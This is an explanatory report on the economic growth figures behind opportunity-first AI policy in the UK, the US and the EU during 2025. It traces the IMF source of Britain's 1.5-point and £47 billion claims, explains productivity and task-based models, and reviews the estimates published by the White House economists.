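# The economic growth figures behind opportunity-first AI policy in 2025: sources, reliability and missing risk costs

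## What the growth figures measure and how they entered AI policy

Opportunity-first AI policy puts AI adoption, investment and competitiveness ahead of precaution against AI's risks. During 2025 the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union all moved towards it, and all three justified faster adoption and lighter regulation partly by the growth, savings and investment they expected from AI. The public mostly encountered these expectations through headline figures, the single numbers that ministers and officials put into plans, speeches and press releases. A headline figure usually rests on a study whose assumptions and conditions don't fit into a press release. Figures that look alike can also measure different things. One may be an annual gain and another a gain spread over ten years, or one may count extra output and another companies' planned spending on data centres.

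### Five documents, September 2024 to July 2025

The first document was Mario Draghi's *The future of European competitiveness*, published on 9 September 2024. A year earlier, in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had asked Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, how the EU could secure growth in the decades ahead. In *Draghi's Report*, Draghi (2024) attributed most of the productivity gap between the EU and the US to the technology sector. He argued that Europe had largely missed the gains that came with the internet and, with an "AI revolution" close at hand, had to move beyond the industries of the previous century. He wanted Europe to lead in new technologies and bring AI into its existing industries, and he blamed "inconsistent and restrictive regulations" for hindering innovative companies that try to grow. The same text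 deals at length with energy prices, defence and dependence on foreign suppliers. It presents AI as one remedy for slow growth, which had worried Europeans since the start of the century.

Britain's plan had a similar starting point, the Labour government's goal of the highest sustained growth in the G7. According to Heywood's review of the plan for the law firm Taylor Wessing, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, commissioned it shortly after Labour came to power. Matt Clifford, chair of the state-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency, wrote it. *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Clifford, 2025) made 50 recommendations on 13 January 2025, and the government said the same day that it would take all of them forward, two with some reservations.

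Clifford found it "hard to imagine" how Britain would reach its growth target without AI, and put the possible gain from adoption at £400 billion by 2030. The case for acting early did not depend on that number. Clifford called it an "asymmetric bet" because, although nobody can say with certainty what AI will look like in a decade, underinvesting seemed much riskier than overinvesting. Today's systems would bring large benefits even if progress slowed, and if progress continued, a country without a stake in advanced AI would see others make the important decisions. Clifford attached no probabilities to this judgement about investment, but it also had consequences for regulation. One recommendation would make every regulator publish each year how it had enabled innovation and growth driven by AI. If that proved too weak, Clifford suggested, ministers should consider a central body with a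 "higher risk tolerance" and the power to issue trial licences that override a sector's rules.

Also in January 2025, the Commission presented its Competitiveness Compass, a five-year framework that builds on Draghi's analysis. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) followed on 9 April. It covers five areas: computing power, data, the development and use of AI in strategic sectors, skills, and easier compliance with the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. Its largest figure is the €200 billion of investment that von der Leyen had said the InvestAI initiative would mobilise. Of the three governments, the EU changed its approach least. The Commission still counted the AI Act's single set of safety rules among Europe's strengths, and proposed to help firms, especially smaller ones, comply with the Act.

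The American document came last, released on 23 July 2025 after Donald Trump ordered it in January. Axios, in *White House releases AI action plan* (2025), described its focus as beating China and speeding up the technology at home. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens with a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and presents growth and new jobs as the result of using the technology widely. In the full text, which the policy archive AGORA keeps as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), officials identified slow adoption by large, established organisations as the bottleneck. They blamed distrust and complex regulation, but also a lack of clear standards for governance and for reducing risk, so by their account missing rules can hold back adoption as well as excessive ones. Most of the remedies, however, aimed to reduce regulation. Trump had already rescinded the Biden administration's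 executive order on AI, and the plan told agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI and to weigh a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they hand out AI-related funds. It also asked the national standards institute to start work on measuring how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks, which means the administration was acting on an expectation of growth while still seeking evidence for it.

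Commentators describe this period as a turn from AI safety to AI opportunity, wording that goes back to a speech by the American vice-president, Vance (2025), in Paris on 11 February 2025. Earlier international summits in the United Kingdom and South Korea had concentrated on safety. *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* records him telling delegates that the subject was now "AI opportunity" and warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* credits the speech with resetting the international debate. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed it as a "paradigm shift" and added that Britain had recently renamed its AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute. A free-market think tank and a business lobby had reasons to make the change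 sound large, but Heywood notes that the British government also described its own plan as dealing less with safety than with productivity and growth. No government gave up safety work. Clifford wanted the Safety Institute to grow, and the White House asked for research on understanding and controlling AI systems and for tests of the national-security risks of the most advanced ones. But growth became a higher priority relative to safety, and policy came to depend more on the growth figures.

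### Productivity, levels and rates

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. A country's total output equals the number of hours worked multiplied by output per hour, so when ageing reduces the hours worked, output per hour must rise to keep total output from falling. Draghi expected the EU's workforce to be shrinking by close to 2 million people a year by 2040, and calculated that productivity growth at the average rate since 2015 would only keep the EU's output constant until 2050.

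Labour productivity can rise for two main reasons. One is capital deepening, a rise in equipment, software and buildings per worker. The other is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains: better methods, better organisation, the same staff and machines producing more. In its simplest form the textbook relation is

*growth in labour productivity = growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per worker)*

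If capital earns 40% of all income and capital per worker rises by 5%, labour productivity rises by 2% even if total factor productivity (TFP) does not change. The distinction matters for AI because the industry is building data centres on a very large scale. That construction has to be paid for, and it can raise labour productivity through capital deepening alone. TFP growth is closer to what people mean when they say that AI makes work more efficient. An investment total such as InvestAI's €200 billion measures the money going in, not the resulting output or the growth in either kind of productivity.

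A second confusion is between the level of output and its growth rate. Take an imaginary economy that produces 100 this year and grows by 1% a year. After ten years it produces about 110.5. If AI raises the level of output by 1.5% over the decade, the economy produces about 112.1 instead, then goes back to growing at 1% and stays about 1.5% larger than it would have been. If AI raises the growth rate by 1.5 percentage points, from 1% to 2.5% a year, the economy produces 128 after ten years. That is about 16% more than without AI, and the gap keeps widening for as long as the faster growth lasts. Changes in a rate are measured in percentage points, so a writer who shortens "1.5 percentage points a year" to "1.5%" turns the second claim into the first, or leaves it unclear which is meant.

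Serious estimates often include both growth rates and output levels, and a politician could honestly quote either. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) projects that AI's yearly contribution to US growth will peak at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s and then fade almost to nothing, but that AI will have raised the level of output by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075.

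Whether a growth figure is a forecast or a scenario matters as much as its unit. A forecast is what its author expects to happen, while a scenario is what a model produces under certain assumptions, without any claim that they will hold. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a scenario from a team at Yale, who used predictions from a survey of economists and technologists to work out what would happen to the US budget if productivity rose by 2.5% a year for five years, compared with 1.8% over the last decade. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* cites a forecast from the Congressional Budget Office, the US Congress's official forecaster, which in February 2026 expected investment in AI and its use to make total factor productivity grow 0.1 percentage points a year faster over the next decade. The Yale team's extra 0.7 points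 and the budget office's 0.1 don't necessarily conflict, because only the second is a forecast. They also cover different periods and may not refer to the same kind of productivity.

### The task-based formula

Many estimates of AI's effect on a whole economy come from a task-based model, a method that adds up savings on the separate tasks that make up jobs. Arnon, who works at the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, takes the method from a 2024 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu. In slightly simplified form it is one line of multiplication:

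*gain in the level of output = share of tasks exposed × share of those where AI is adopted × average cost saving × labour's share of costs*

For example, if drafting documents accounts for 2% of all costs in an economy and AI makes it 25% cheaper, the economy saves 0.5% of its costs and can produce roughly 0.5% more with the same resources. Multiplying a task's share of costs by its percentage saving in this way is an application of Hulten's theorem, an approximation that works best when the changes are small.

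Exposure, the first factor, is the share of tasks or jobs that AI could affect, whether by helping workers or by replacing them. Modellers weight it by pay, so an hour of a programmer's work counts for more than an hour of a cleaner's. Much of what AI can do may never be worth the trouble or expense, so the second factor is adoption. Arnon splits this into the share of exposed tasks that firms could automate profitably and the share of those that firms have automated by a given year. The cost saving usually comes from workplace studies that compare people using an AI tool with people working without one. These studies mostly measure time saved, which reduces the wage bill but not the cost of offices and machines, so modellers multiply the saving by the last factor, labour's share of costs.

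This example uses invented inputs. It assumes that AI could affect 40% of tasks, that firms adopt it for a quarter of those, that it cuts labour costs by 25% where they do, and that labour makes up 60% of total costs. AI is then used for 10% of all tasks, which saves 2.5% of labour costs. Multiplying by labour's 60% share gives a gain of 1.5%, or about 0.15 percentage points of extra growth a year over ten years. The other rows change one or two of these inputs.

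| Invented case | Tasks exposed | Adoption | Cost saving | Labour's share | Gain in output after ten years | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | 25% | 25% | 60% | 1.5% | 0.15 points |
| Larger saving | 40% | 25% | 40% | 60% | 2.4% | 0.24 points |
| Wider adoption | 40% | 50% | 25% | 60% | 3.0% | 0.30 points |
| Both | 40% | 50% | 40% | 60% | 4.8% | 0.47 points |

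The last result is more than three times the first, although no input changed dramatically. Adoption doubled and the saving rose by three fifths, and the formula multiplies the two (2 × 1.6 = 3.2). Either saving is consistent with the workplace studies that Arnon collects, which find gains of about 10% to 55%. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) assumes much larger gains than these and, with the same arithmetic, arrives at about 20% over ten years. A headline figure from a task-based model is therefore hard to judge without knowing the adoption and savings assumptions behind it.

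Arnon notes that the formula also omits changes in product quality, which could be for better or worse; new products and new kinds of work; and AI's effect on innovation, which could raise or lower productivity growth. The formula also excludes the capital deepening that AI sets off, which would add to the result. It has no term for damage, so an accident or widespread misuse would not change the result. The result therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on AI's effect.

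### The gain from AI and the gain from a policy

Every figure in the table is a gross effect, meaning the difference between an economy with AI and the same economy without it. No government in 2025 was choosing between those two economies, because firms were already buying AI tools and would have bought more under almost any policy. To justify a particular measure, such as a subsidy or the repeal of a rule, a government needs an estimate of the policy effect, which is the extra gain that the measure itself causes.

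The gross effect of AI can be much larger than the effect of a policy that promotes it. If adoption in the starting case would reach 25% anyway and a government programme lifts it to 27%, the gross effect of AI is 1.62% of output, of which the programme contributes 0.12% of output. A minister who credited the programme with the whole 1.62% would overstate its value by a factor of more than thirteen.

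Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the current edition of the rules for appraising public spending and regulation, British officials should describe "business as usual", the outcome they expect if the proposal does not go ahead, and keep it on the shortlist as the benchmark for every other option. They should also reduce their estimates of benefits to correct for optimism bias, the proven tendency of appraisals to assume too much, and test how the result changes when a key assumption changes. One such test is to find the switching value, the level of an assumption at which the option stops being value for money. If the invented programme cost 0.06% of output a year, for example, its switching value would be an adoption rate of 26%, because the programme would have to raise adoption at least one percentage point above what firms would have reached by themselves to pay for itself.

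## The UK's £47 billion a year and the IMF model behind it

When the British government took up Clifford's plan on 13 January 2025, it gave two figures for the whole economy in a press release, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025). It cited the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for the claim that AI, if "fully embraced", could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year. It added that these gains, if fully realised, could be worth up to an average of £47 billion to the country each year over a decade, but gave no source or working for this second figure.

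Both numbers were part of the publicity. Neither appears in the government's formal response to Clifford, which answers his 50 recommendations one by one, or in the same day's ministerial statement, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (UK Parliament, 2025).

### How the claim reached the press release

The IMF had published its UK numbers nine months earlier, on 16 April 2024. That day, Bloomberg's *IMF Expects UK Economy to Be Big Growth Winner From AI Boom* (2024) reported a productivity gain of 0.9% to 1.5% a year and an economy up to 16% larger. About a week later Dorrell, a columnist for the London business paper City AM, argued in *The IMF says the UK is primed to benefit from AI* that politicians of all parties should champion policies to secure these benefits quickly. Britain was a few months from an election, and both main parties needed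 growth that didn't cost public money.

After Labour won, the Tony Blair Institute, a former Labour prime minister's think tank, used the top of the range. *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State* put the possible gain at up to 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade, if savings like those it projected for the public sector scaled up to the wider economy. It called the timing "highly uncertain".

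The government's earliest datable use of the 1.5% figure was in *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits*, published on 26 July 2024 to announce Clifford's appointment. The announcement said Britain "could ultimately see" productivity gains of up to 1.5% a year, but warned that the effect depended on how AI developed and spread, and that "realisation could be gradual". Ministers gave Parliament the same sentence, including both warnings.

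By January officials had dropped the warning about timing. They kept the condition that Britain must fully embrace AI, which suited a government asking people to do so. They still wrote "as much as" to mark 1.5 as a maximum, but left out the 0.9 at the bottom of the IMF's range, so readers could not tell how far below 1.5 the estimate went. They also changed "percent" to "percentage points", which made the claim clearer without altering it.

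In June 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked what assessment the government had made of AI's effect on growth. The Treasury minister Livermore (2025, *Business*) replied on 8 July by citing the IMF's 1.5 points, now on condition that Britain embraces AI "fully and safely". He also cited a review of technology adoption based partly on what businesses had said. The Treasury was still relying on the IMF's number a year after the government first used it.

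### A model built to study inequality

The range comes from Box 3.3 of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, a two-page insert by Marina Tavares. The surrounding chapter, by Li, Maggi and colleagues (2024), is about why global growth has slowed. They projected global growth of only 2.8% by the end of the decade unless governments changed policy or new technologies helped, so the AI gains in the box would be added to that projection.

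Tavares wrote that productivity gains in the UK "are expected to range from 0.9 to 1.5 percent a year", compared with 0.1% to 0.8% for the world. The difference reflects Britain's infrastructure, its skills and the kinds of jobs people do. In advanced economies, 27% of workers are in jobs where AI could affect many tasks but would probably help workers more than replace them. The share is 16% in emerging markets and 8% in low-income countries.

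Tavares calibrated the model to the UK, setting its starting values to match British data, because the country is highly exposed to AI and has good data on what households own. Tavares and several IMF colleagues had built the model to find out who would gain and who would lose from AI, so they needed to know who owns shares and who lives on wages alone. A growth forecaster has little need for that information.

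A fuller account of the mechanism is in Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, the published version of the research behind the box. They divide the economy into occupations and each occupation into tasks, which either people or capital can perform. "Capital" here includes AI systems. Pay then follows from a short formula:

*wage in an occupation = (1 − α) × η × total output ÷ number of workers in the occupation*

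The first symbol, α, is the share of the occupation's tasks that capital performs. The second, η, is the weight of the occupation's products in the whole economy. A third, ψ, stands for how productive workers are at the tasks they keep, and affects wages through total output. AI enters through each of them:

- Displacement raises α. Capital takes over tasks from people, and because the model treats capital as the cheaper way of doing any task it can do, output rises. The return on capital rises too, households accumulate more of it, and output rises again.
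- Complementarity raises η in occupations where AI supports people's judgement, such as medicine or law. The weights must add up to one, so this mostly moves income from some occupations to others.
- The productivity channel raises ψ, so that people produce more in the tasks they still perform.

Workers in this model can lose tasks but not their jobs, and they can't change occupation. These assumptions make inequality easier to study, but they also fix the amount of labour, so labour productivity grows exactly as fast as output. The model doesn't account for people who spend a year out of work.

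Box 3.3 has two scenarios. The first includes displacement and strong complementarity, and British output rises by almost 10% through capital deepening and a small increase in TFP. The second adds the productivity channel, and output rises by 16% and TFP by almost 4%. Both results compare the economy before AI with the economy after it has fully adjusted, and Tavares says most of the gain comes in the first ten years.

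### What the IMF assumed and what it found

The box is too short to list its assumptions, but most of them are in an IMF staff paper from January 2024, *Gen-AI*, by Mauro Cazzaniga and seven colleagues, including Tavares. *Gen-AI* assumes that the economy adopts AI "at its maximum potential" and that labour's share of national income falls by 5.5 percentage points. That figure is how much the share fell in the UK between 1980 and 2014, when firms were automating routine work. The paper presents a repeat of that fall as one possible scenario and does not claim that AI would cause it.

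The third assumption is the headline figure itself. In the most favourable scenario, the staff set the strength of the productivity channel so that workers' productivity would grow close to 1.5 percentage points a year faster in the first ten years. They chose this value with reference to a 2023 paper by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs, and described it as the lower end of what firm-level studies had found. Those studies cover firms that adopt AI, so the whole economy would gain as much only if adoption were close to universal, as the staff assumed.

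The 1.5 points were therefore an input to the model, which was used to estimate the effects on wages, wealth and interest rates. The 16% rise in output largely restates the same assumption, since growth of 1.5% a year for ten years compounds to 16.1%. The lower end of the range is closer to a finding because it was not set directly, but it depends heavily on the assumed fall in labour's share. Tavares does not explain how the box arrives at 0.9% to 1.5%, but the figures are consistent with spreading the two output gains over ten years, since 0.9% a year compounds to 9.4%, or "almost 10%", and 1.5% to 16%.

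The January paper had to assume an amount to study who would benefit if AI raised productivity a great deal, and borrowing one from earlier research is ordinary practice. The problem arose in April, when Tavares wrote that gains of this size "are expected". This turned a scenario into an expectation within the IMF, before any British official used the figure. The government was therefore repeating the IMF's language fairly when it wrote that "the IMF estimates" the gain.

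By the same arithmetic, most of the headline productivity gain would come from capital deepening. A TFP gain of almost 4% over ten years is about 0.4% a year. If output per worker grows by an extra 1.5% a year, capital deepening must supply the other 1.1 points, nearly three quarters of the total. This too is a reconstruction, but it uses the IMF's inputs. Under the textbook relation in the previous section, with capital earning 40% of income, capital per worker would have to rise by about 30% within ten years. Firms and households would have to pay for the additional data centres, software and equipment, and would expect a return.

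That matters because the press release introduced both numbers with a promise of "more money in the pockets of working people". In the IMF staff paper's best scenario, total income rises for all workers, from 2% for the lowest paid to almost 14% for the highest. But total income includes rent and investment returns, which go mostly to people who are well off. Rockall and colleagues report wages separately. In their version of the scenario with added productivity, output rises by 12.2% and average wages by 1.6%, in total, not per year. Without the added productivity, average wages rise by 0.2%.

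The 2025 paper's 12.2% is also lower than the 16% from a year earlier, for what appears to be the same scenario. Spread over ten years, 12.2% would come to 1.2% a year, but the paper places the change between 2014 and 2048, which makes it about 0.3% a year. Every annual figure here depends on how quickly the change happens, and a comparison of the economy before and after AI cannot show that.

Rockall and colleagues also give a reason to think the gain in output could be larger. In an extended version of the model, firms decide where AI is worth its cost. They adopt far more of it, because AI is suited to the work of highly paid people, and replacing an hour of that work saves more than replacing an hour of low-paid work. Output rises by 20.7%, but TFP rises by only 1.7% and average wages fall by 0.5%, because almost all of the additional output comes from more capital and goes to the owners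 of that capital.

### Reconstructing the £47 billion

No official working is available, but the £47 billion is most likely 1.5% of the UK's annual output. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, July 2026) values a loss of 2.72% of output at about £82 billion a year, which implies a total output of about £3 trillion. 1.5% of £3 trillion is £45 billion. If output starts at £2.9 trillion and grows by 1.5% a year, it averages £3.15 trillion over the following decade, and 1.5% of that is £47 billion. The match doesn't prove that officials calculated the figure this way, but this method would explain the word "average".

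If so, AI adds £47 billion to output from one year to the next. These additions accumulate, so the country's gain in a typical year of the decade is larger than £47 billion. The table shows this for an economy that would otherwise stay at £3 trillion.

| Meaning of "1.5 points a year for a decade" | Value |
|---|---|
| Output added in the first year | £45 billion |
| Gain compared with no AI, average over the ten years | £259 billion a year |
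| Gain compared with no AI, in the tenth year | £482 billion a year |

The press release therefore understated its own claim. If AI raises growth by 1.5 points a year, the average benefit would be more than five times £47 billion a year, and the annual benefit would be about ten times £47 billion by the end of the period. An average benefit of £47 billion a year, in the ordinary sense, requires AI to raise growth by slightly less than 0.3 points a year.

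The consultancy BCG's report *The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity* allows a rough check on this. Its scenarios add 0.3 to 0.8 points a year to productivity growth and produce cumulative gains of £400 billion to £1 trillion over a decade. Ten years at £47 billion would be £470 billion, near the bottom of that range, where the assumed boost is about a fifth of the government's. The Tony Blair Institute's rapid-adoption scenario also depends on gains that accumulate, with faster growth bringing in up to £40 billion a year of additional tax within a decade. If the economy were only £47 billion larger, the state would have to take 85% of the increase to collect that much.

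Keir Starmer, the prime minister, raised a second difficulty that January when he spoke of AI doubling productivity, because doubling the level of productivity is different from doubling its growth rate. With an extra 1.5% a year, output per worker would take 47 years to reach twice the level it would have had without AI. The growth rate could double much sooner, provided it would otherwise have been 1.5% a year or less. That would still be a remarkable change in Britain, where productivity growth has been weak for two decades, but a much smaller one than doubling productivity.

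The £47 billion is a gross effect on any reading. The press release presented the plan and its measures directly after this figure, but did not estimate how much of the gain the 50 recommendations would cause.

### Smaller estimates from the IMF itself

Later official estimates for the UK were lower. In November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility, the country's budget watchdog, estimated that AI could raise productivity growth by up to 0.8 percentage points within ten years. According to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025), the Office expected most of the effect in the second half of that period and stressed that the size of the effect was highly uncertain.

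In the IMF's July 2026 paper, Bellon and colleagues cite 2025 research by Florian Misch and others at the Fund, which put the UK's TFP gains from AI at 0.1% to 0.5% a year in the medium term. That is well above the European average and level with the United States. The range includes the TFP gain of about 0.4% a year in the IMF's 2024 scenario. The 1.5% figure from that scenario referred to labour productivity, so it isn't directly comparable. The IMF's view of how much more efficient AI could make the British economy hardly changed between 2024 and 2026.

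The estimate of output did change. Rockall is also an author of the 2026 paper, which uses the version of the model in which firms choose how much AI to adopt. The team assumed that AI saves 27% of costs on the tasks it takes over, the average from three experiments published in 2023, and that the economy adjusts twice as fast as it did to earlier automation. On these assumptions, output is about 3% higher after five years and 8% higher after ten, with TFP up by 1.4%. Eight per cent in ten years is 0.8% a year, roughly half the government's headline figure and slightly below the bottom of the 2024 range.

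| Version of the model | Rise in output | Rise in TFP | Period | Output gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, strong complementarity | almost 10% | small | mostly ten years | 0.9% |
| Li and colleagues, with added productivity | 16% | almost 4% | mostly ten years | 1.5% |
| Rockall and colleagues, baseline | 10.6% | 1.4% | 2014–2048 | 0.3% |
| Rockall and colleagues, with added productivity | 12.2% | – | 2014–2048 | 0.3% |
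| Rockall and colleagues, firms choose adoption | 20.7% | 1.7% | 2014–2048 | 0.6% |
| Bellon and colleagues, baseline | 8.0% | 1.4% | ten years | 0.8% |

The last column spreads each gain evenly over its period, using ten years for the first two rows. In every row with both numbers, output rises several times as much as TFP. Bellon and colleagues note in a footnote that British firms buy much of their AI from foreign companies, and that the output figure may overstate what stays in the country when the investment takes the form of services from abroad. The TFP figure does not have this problem.

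The 8% may also be too low. The experiments behind the 27% tested tools much weaker than those now on sale. The model is calibrated to the economy's present structure, so it leaves out most new products and kinds of work, and it excludes AI that speeds up research. Bellon and colleagues acknowledge that current estimates could prove conservative for this last reason, and they ask readers to treat their scenarios as illustrations, not as a forecast. However, their baseline assumes that the government has already dealt with slow planning decisions, high energy costs and the shortage of finance for growing firms, which makes it much more favourable than "business as usual" in the Treasury's sense.

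Unlike the press release, the 2026 paper also estimates the effects of policy. Bellon and colleagues model uncertainty about regulation as a limit on the tasks for which firms will use AI. Halving that uncertainty would raise output by a further 1.7 percentage points after ten years. Training or recruiting enough specialists to halve the pay premium for AI skills would add 1.6 points. The two policies reinforce each other, and together they would increase the output gain by about two thirds, to roughly 13%. That is about 1.3% a year, which is below the 1.5 points even with both policies and all the favourable conditions of the baseline.

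The estimate for regulation rests on thin evidence. The team assumed that uncertainty holds back 20% of potential adoption because about that share of executives in a survey by the accounting firm PwC reported significant regulatory limits. However, the share of executives who report limits doesn't show what share of tasks is affected. The reform they have in mind would clarify which uses the law permits and strengthen legal protections, rather than deregulate. They deliberately leave half of the constraint in place because it consists of substantive safety and accountability requirements, such as keeping a qualified professional responsible for clinical decisions.

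### The switch to OECD figures

During 2026 the government switched to estimates from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research body for mostly rich countries. It now cited a range of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, worth £55 billion to £140 billion by 2030. This was an improvement in one respect, because the public could see a lower estimate, which in percentage points was less than a third of the upper one.

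The new sums of £55 billion and £140 billion are harder to compare with the earlier £47 billion. In a £3 trillion economy, they equal 1.8% and 4.7% of output. Four years of growth at the OECD's rates would accumulate to about 1.6% and 5.3%, so the new sums look like the total gain reached by 2030, whereas the £47 billion looks like a single year's addition. Calculated on the new basis, the old assumption of 1.5 points would have produced around £180 billion by 2030. The change of basis would explain why the largest sum tripled from £47 billion to £140 billion even though the government had lowered its highest growth assumption from 1.5 points to 1.3.

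## Growth claims in America's AI Action Plan and the White House economists' paper

The British government took its growth figure from the IMF. Six months later, the American government released its AI Action Plan, the White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), which has no forecast of growth, productivity, wages or tax revenue in its 23 pages of text and 30 footnotes. The statement closest to a forecast is that a revived American chip industry will create "thousands" of well-paid jobs. The footnotes cite laws, executive orders, official memoranda and a few technical publications, but no economic study.

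The introduction is still full of economic hopes. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed it with David Sacks, the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. They expected AI to bring "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance" at the same time. The industrial revolution would consist of new materials, drugs and ways of producing energy, the information revolution of new kinds of education and media, and the renaissance of discoveries in science and mathematics and new forms of art. They also expected breakthroughs in medicine and manufacturing to raise every American's standard of living, but gave no dates or amounts for any of these predictions.

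### A case built on rivalry

The three officials wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They argued that private companies will build that ecosystem if the government lets them, so the government should remove the rules and permit requirements that slow them down.

This argument concerns America's position relative to its rivals, so it doesn't depend on a growth forecast. A country that fears coming second has a reason to hurry whether AI adds 1% to output or 20%. Clifford's "asymmetric bet" in Britain didn't depend on a forecast either. But the size of the gain matters once officials have to give something up for it. The plan proposes to streamline or reduce regulations under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act so that companies can build data centres sooner. Without an estimate of the benefit, nobody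 can judge how much extra pollution would be worth accepting.

The idea of a race also accounts for the military benefits better than the economic ones. On its summary page for the plan, the White House attributes growth to the uses of technology. If that is right, a country can gain a lot from AI developed abroad, as many countries without a computer industry gained from computers. The administration even wants this, since the plan would export complete American AI systems to every country willing to join an alliance. The leading country would still earn the profits on those sales and have more influence over standards, but the officials did not estimate the value of these advantages.

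America's AI Action Plan cites one source for its claim that regulation does harm, Vice President Vance's speech in Paris. The plan's first recommended action is to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI. Officials had therefore decided that regulation was an important obstacle before they set out to identify the rules responsible.

The White House was also optimistic about jobs, assuring workers that AI would complement their work and not replace it, yet the plan includes money for retraining people who lose their jobs to AI. To forecast growth, officials would have had to decide whether AI would displace workers, because displacement is one of the main sources of extra output in models like the IMF's. Instead, they proposed a research hub in the Department of Labor to study the effects on workers and prepare scenarios for different levels of impact.

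### Orders, comments and speeches

The material around the plan adds little evidence on growth. According to CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, the three officials wrote the plan in the 180 days that Trump's January 2025 executive order allowed. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* reports that the public consultation drew more than 10,000 comments. The administration had asked which policies would sustain American dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies, so it was seeking proposals more than evidence about the size of the benefits. If respondents submitted growth forecasts, the plan does not use them, and its footnotes cite no comments.

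On the day of the release, Trump signed three more executive orders. According to VOV World, a Vietnamese state broadcaster, they cover faster construction of data centres, exports of American AI, and political neutrality in the models the government uses. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected praise from industry, much of it in general terms about leadership and growth. For example, the head of the oil company Chevron recalled American triumphs in earlier industrial eras, "from steel to energy".

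The economic figure Vance used in Paris was for spending. He expected the world to spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, with more than half going to the United States, and he credited the country's open regulatory environment for its investment in research. He compared AI with the steam engine and with Bessemer steel, the first steel that factories could make cheaply in bulk, and warned that the new industrial revolution would "never come to pass" if overregulation deterred innovators. Taken literally, the warning makes the effect of policy as large as the entire gain from AI. The IMF's 2026 paper on Britain, which modelled regulatory uncertainty, found a much smaller effect. Halving the uncertainty added 1.7 percentage points to a gain of 8%.

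A year after the Paris speech, spending was ahead of schedule. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that just four American companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year. He compared the sum with the cost of the Moon landings.

### Nine estimates, from 1% to more than 45%

The president's Council of Economic Advisers published growth estimates in January 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*. Much the same text and table appear in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, chapter 5 of the 2026 *Economic Report of the President*, the administration's annual report on the economy. Because the two publications present the same analysis, they do not confirm each other.

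The Council collected nine estimates of AI's effect on output and made none of its own. Four are by economists at universities and international financial institutions: Daron Acemoglu, Cristian Alonso and colleagues, Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, and Robin Hanson. One is Arnon's projection for the Penn Wharton Budget Model. The rest come from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, the consultancies McKinsey and PwC, and the bank Goldman Sachs. The table orders them by their highest value. The last column, which is not from the Council, spreads each gain evenly over its period.

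| Estimate | Gain in the level of output | Time span | Area | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Wharton (2025) | 1.5% | 10 years | US | 0.15 points |
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.9–1.6% | 10 years | US | 0.1–0.2 points |
| Oxford Economics (2024) | 1.8–4% | 8 years | US | 0.2–0.5 points |
| McKinsey (2023) | 2.4–4.1% | long run | world | – |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 7% | 10 years | world | 0.7 points |
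| PwC (2025) | 1–15% | 10 years | world | 0.1–1.4 points |
| Alonso and colleagues (2022) | 4.7–19.5% | long run | US | – |
| Aldasoro and colleagues (2024) | 20–45% | 10 years | US | 1.8–3.8 points |
| Hanson (2001) | not a level: growth of 45% a year | no fixed span | world | – |

Britain's headline figure of 1.5 percentage points a year would fall just above PwC's highest case and below Aldasoro's lowest. Aldasoro's range covers only the versions of the model in which AI affects every sector at least somewhat.

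The Council summarises the list by saying that AI could raise GDP by 1% to more than 45%, but this range mixes gains in the level of output with annual growth rates. In Aldasoro's highest case, output after ten years is 45% higher than it would otherwise have been, while Hanson's 45% is growth every year in an economy where machines can do all human work. Ten years at Hanson's rate would make the economy about 41 times as large. In the *Economic Report* the White House replaced Hanson's number in the table with "See note" but kept the summary sentence. A smaller inconsistency is that PwC's range starts at 1% in the table but at 8% in the text, where the Council classes it among the high estimates.

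### How the Council handles uncertainty

The economists attribute the wide range to uncertainty about AI's economic characteristics. They assign no probabilities, calculate no average and endorse none of the nine estimates. Their presentation still favours the higher estimates. It opens by predicting, without qualification, that generative AI "will initiate" a profound economic transformation, and it dismisses only the bottom of the range. The Council notes that AI-related investment raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, "seemingly ruling out the lowest few estimates".

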